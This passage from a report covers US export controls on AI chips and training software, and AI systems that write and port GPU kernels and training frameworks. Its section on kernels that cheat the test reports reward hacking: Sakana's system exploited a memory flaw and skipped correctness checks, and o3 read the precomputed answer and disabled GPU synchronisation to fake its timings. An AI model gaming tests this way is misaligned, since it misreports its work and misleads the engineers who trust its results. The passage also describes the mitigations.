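The November rule targets the computers instead. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the government had long regarded renting out computing capacity as a service outside the EAR. Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

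"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure of arithmetic speed as in the earlier chip rules. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H100s

That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months at the speed DeepSeek achieved. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several sites. It also applies if a data centre buys the chips first and starts serving such a customer later. Providers that have already done this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

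Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers both the chips and their associated software and technology. It does not cover public frameworks or engines, because published software is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that loses its rented GPUs can keep using Megatron-LM and vLLM on its remaining chips.

### Whether to restrict the most useful code

The November limit counts a chip's peak speed, regardless of how much of that speed the software uses. EUROPA trained its test model fourteen times as fast on the same GPUs by changing only the software. A Chinese company that achieved the same gain on 758 rented H100s would get far more training done while getting no closer to the limit. If the government restricts chips because of what people can train on them, it has a similar reason to restrict code that makes each chip more productive.

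A control would probably have to be narrow, covering, for instance, communication code for very large clusters or kernels for the newest chips. The rule on firearm files is a precedent for removing a small category from the published-software exclusion. The encryption rules offer a justification, since the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt and not for the ideas it conveys. A training framework is also functional, although it needs data and a great many chips to produce a model.

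*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, requires the government to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, whether a control would harm its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Public infrastructure code is a poor candidate for control on all three criteria.

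Much of the best code is Chinese, including DeepEP, verl and TileLang. American developers build on it, so they would also lose if the two countries stopped sharing such code.

China could also restrict these releases. Inno3 finds no exception for public or open-source software in China's 2020 export control law or 2024 regulations, and China's list of restricted technologies includes AI. DeepSeek still published its code for Huawei's chips in September and December 2026. The European Union, by contrast, excludes software "in the public domain" from its export controls on terms similar to the American ones, so European projects could keep publishing code that American projects had to withhold.

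Much of the burden of an export control would fall on American users. Large companies such as Google could use their own software, but universities and startups such as Arcee or Reflection would have to apply for access or write their own.

Publication is also very hard to reverse. Copies of today's frameworks are on computers worldwide, and their licences let people keep sharing them. A new rule could affect only later versions, and only by restricting who may download them. Such restrictions might resemble the encryption rules, which for some controlled products require a website to check the addresses of foreign computers for signs of a government user, warn every recipient that the software is controlled, and get each one to confirm that no government will use it. Someone willing to lie or to borrow a computer in another country could get past these checks, and the project would lose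 the open access that brings in outside contributors.

Some controls might still delay a competitor, though Cottier estimated only two weeks to two months for GPT-3's training code. That delay would be more useful to the government for code that only one American company had, and companies are least likely to publish such code.

An American export control would also face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider the code's practical functions. Inno3 credits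 these cases with forcing the government to relax its rules on published encryption.

The precedents are weaker than they sound. The court in *Bernstein* withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government eased its rules before the rehearing. A developer who wanted to publish a restricted training framework could argue that engineers read source code to learn from it, as they did with Megatron-LM. The government could reply that it was controlling what the program does on thousands of chips, an argument that remains open under *Junger*.

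## AI systems that write infrastructure code, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, only a small number of specialists could write fast kernels. A company that kept its kernels private could expect competitors to need weeks or months of specialist work to replace them. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built around its Gemini language models, had improved on kernel designs by Google's experts. By November 2026 another AI system had moved part of Anthropic's serving software to AMD's chips in about three days. Withholding code protects its owner less if such systems can also rebuild a program from a published description.

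### Writing kernels by trial and error

Most of these systems work in a loop. A language model writes a kernel, and the system compiles it, runs it on sample inputs, and compares its output with that of a slower reference program known to be correct. If the outputs agree, the system times the kernel. It then returns the time, or the error message if the kernel failed, to the model, which writes another version.

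AlphaEvolve develops many candidate programs at once. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an engineer supplies instructions, some starting code and an evaluator program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database, has the language model change them, and returns only the best correct ones to it. It also preserves some variety in length and complexity so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

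Google used it to find better tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and worked only from measured running times. Its rule for choosing tiles made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than rules designed by human experts. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 per cent of its own time, so this one must have taken up roughly

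0.01 ÷ 0.19 = 5 per cent

of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. Google DeepMind says such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

Google Cloud has since offered AlphaEvolve to other businesses. According to daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a transformer, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to speed up the training of a model of molecular forces fourfold. These gains are much larger than Google's own, perhaps because the customers' code had been less well tuned.

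### Kernels that cheat the test

A system that optimizes code for measured speed may exploit flaws in the test instead of making the code faster. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Users who ran the code found that one kernel, listed as about 150 times as fast, was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test code and sometimes avoided the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise if the test runs the reference code first and then frees the memory that holds its answer. The new kernel may get the same memory for its output, so a kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer in place and takes almost no time.

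METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described another case in June 2025. It had asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast kernel. o3's code searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the command that makes the CPU wait for the GPU. A CPU normally hands work to the GPU and carries on, so without that command the test's timer stops before the GPU has finished.

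Tests have to allow for rounding differences, but some allow too much. If a test accepts errors of up to 0.01 and the correct outputs are all near 0.001, a kernel that writes only zeros will pass. Developers can prevent some misleading results by testing several input sizes, clearing the memory between runs and keeping the timer where the model can't change it.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels, cites a July study whose title includes the question of whether such kernels "actually beat PyTorch". *CommBench* (2026) cites another study on training models to write Triton kernels "without cheating".

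*GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, uses agents in its Together Compiler to rewrite kernels. In the company's own benchmarks, the agents raised output per GPU by up to 3.7 times on AMD's MI355X. An engineer must approve every change before customers' requests run on it, however well the code did in tests. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system that automates both the writing and the validation of kernels.

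### Moving a model to another chip

Anthropic has announced that Claude ported one of its leading models to AMD chips. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports a July 2026 talk in which Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said an engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips and told it to get the machine running. 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, adds that Claude worked through the weekend. On Monday the engineer had a chart showing the model running steadily faster on the new hardware.

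李 calls this a complete port, but Anthropic later gave investors a narrower account of what appears to be the same work. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview ported or wrote nearly 100 per cent of the kernels in about three days, with little human help. Anthropic said the traditional method takes 6 to 12 months. According to a footnote, the result covered only prefill for one Anthropic model, not decode or training.

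The comparison suggests a 60- to 120-fold reduction in time, but the longer period may cover a broader job than prefill for one model. 快科技 describes the speed as usable and gives no comparison with Nvidia's chips. It mentions no correctness test either, although Anthropic could have compared the output with that of the same model already running on other hardware. Anthropic was also presenting these figures to sell shares.

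Downing (2026) argues in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia. 快科技 is more cautious, noting that CUDA still has mature tools and that one limited port can't show whether its advantage is disappearing. Meta is pursuing the same idea with KernelEvolve, which writes kernels for the several kinds of chip that run its advertising models. Import AI (2026) quotes Meta's hope that agents will become a "universal compilation layer" and adapt to new hardware without manual porting.

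### Building a whole training framework

In mid-2025, leading models still struggled to reproduce known improvements to a small training program, even with detailed hints. Less than a year later, an agent built by the Chinese company ModelBest wrote an entire pretraining framework, ForgeTrain. Jin (2026) reports that ForgeTrain trained 10 per cent faster than Nvidia's Megatron-LM. On 64 H100 GPUs, it reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 44 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for Megatron-LM.

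ModelBest's engineers made no manual edits. The agent read reference code, wrote its own version, launched a training job and used the logs to diagnose any failure. It kept a change only if the result passed a predefined check. ForgeTrain then completed a full training run of a 500-million-parameter model. This is a stronger test than comparing one kernel's output because small errors can accumulate during the run. But a model of that size needs only about 8 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer states, so every H100 could hold a complete copy. ForgeTrain used only data parallelism, which avoided the difficult work of splitting layers across GPUs or sending tokens between experts.

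*PithTrain* (2026) presents a public mixture-of-experts (MoE) framework designed for agents to modify. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 149,000 for Megatron-LM. At ten tokens per line, that is 110,000 tokens against 1.5 million. MLC (2026), which developed PithTrain, points out that current models can process 200,000 to a million tokens at once, so an agent can read the whole framework instead of repeatedly searching it. To measure the benefit, MLC gave the same agent the same tasks in different frameworks and counted its turns, its output tokens and the GPU time it used for testing. The agent worked more efficiently with PithTrain, and training speed was competitive with the production frameworks. However, MLC designed both the framework and the test.

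*A-Train* (2026) describes a single agent that changes a training program's learning algorithm as well as its systems code. Changes to the algorithm are harder to check. A faster kernel should give nearly the same numbers as the old one, but a new learning algorithm is supposed to give different numbers, so the evaluator has to train a model and measure how well it has learned. The paper's conclusion leaves verification for training across many chips to future work.

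### Faults that appear only at scale

A kernel test can take ten seconds on one chip. Beam's main training run used about 3.2 million GPU-hours, enough compute for more than a billion such tests, so an agent can't learn by trial and error from runs of that size.

Rare faults are also harder to find on small clusters. Suppose a bug in communication code freezes one chip every 10,000 chip-hours on average. On an eight-GPU server, it would appear about once in 52 days, and an engineer might never see it. On Beam's 6,144 GPUs, it would stop the run about every 1.6 hours. Other faults depend on the model's state, so a test of the first thousand steps can pass without revealing them. One example is the jumps in loss that Marin could no longer control after 80,000 steps.

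There is little published evidence that AI systems can find and fix such faults. *CommBench* tests whether models can write correct and efficient communication code for GPUs, which goes beyond single-chip kernels. But code that transfers data correctly in a short test can still freeze a run days later.

Agents also need clusters to test their code on. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers complain most about a shortage of stable GPUs for development and testing. AMD has enough GPUs for work on one server, but far too few for work on serving systems that span several. An engineer used to need a couple of servers for development and testing, but can now run dozens of agents that each need their own. If one engineer ran 24 agents with two eight-GPU servers each, the agents would use 384 GPUs. The 2,000 MI355Xs that AMD was adding that month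 would be enough for about five such engineers.

Simulators can do part of this testing, but they reproduce only the faults their developers have modelled. Coding agents therefore reduce the need for engineers but increase the need for test clusters. EUROPA's engineers needed 384 GPUs to find what was slowing their framework, and an agent doing the same job would need similar access. This favours companies that already own many chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia has more than ten times AMD's capacity for internal development.

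### Whether withholding code still protects it

DeepSeek described its serving system in December 2024, but outsiders came close to its speed only after the company released code. A good coding agent might now come much closer using only the description, at least for kernels. That would make a detailed technical report, such as Reflection's account of its private framework Unicron, more useful to a competitor than a similar report would have been two years ago. A company that wants to protect its methods would have to withhold the description too, and perhaps the measured speeds, since an agent's operator could use those speeds to judge how much improvement to look for. Export controls that cover only code would also be less effective.

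The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for everything a lab keeps private. An agent can rediscover a good tile size quickly because each attempt takes seconds, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to find the kind of few-line secret Amodei described. It also can't regenerate data from a description of how someone else filtered it.

Access to the best coding models is also unequal. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview, the model used for the AMD port, generally available, according to LifeArchitect. Anthropic could use the model to work on its own infrastructure, but most competitors could not. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that published code most helps people who could not have written it themselves. A small company with a weaker model and few test chips is still in that group, so withholding code may hold it back even after large rivals can manage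 without it. AlphaEvolve's move from an internal tool to a Google Cloud product suggests that some of the advantage of exclusive access is temporary.

### Why agents still need public code

AlphaEvolve needs starting code and an evaluator, and ForgeTrain's agent worked from reference code. Public frameworks provide starting code and trusted results to compare against. Without an independent reference, an agent that misunderstands a paper can write an incorrect program along with a test that wrongly passes it.

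Open source code also lets agents read the compilers and kernels they call. Shan and colleagues think AMD is well placed for this kind of work because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. Models learn from such code during training too, though none of these results measures how much. How much they learn matters most for less common chips such as Huawei's Ascend, which had few public code examples until recently.

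Shared compilers can be useful even if agents write code directly for each chip. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026) quotes a reply from the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models. They argue that a small, stable compiler can give everyone "shared abstractions and reusable tools" while agents explore their own ways of making code faster. Every attempt uses tokens and time, so an agent that has to rebuild these tools has less of both for finding faster code.

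Shared code is also easier to repair than separate copies, as the message-handling flaw in vLLM and SGLang showed. If every company has an agent write a private engine, each may have to find and fix the same mistake itself, and outsiders won't be able to look for it.
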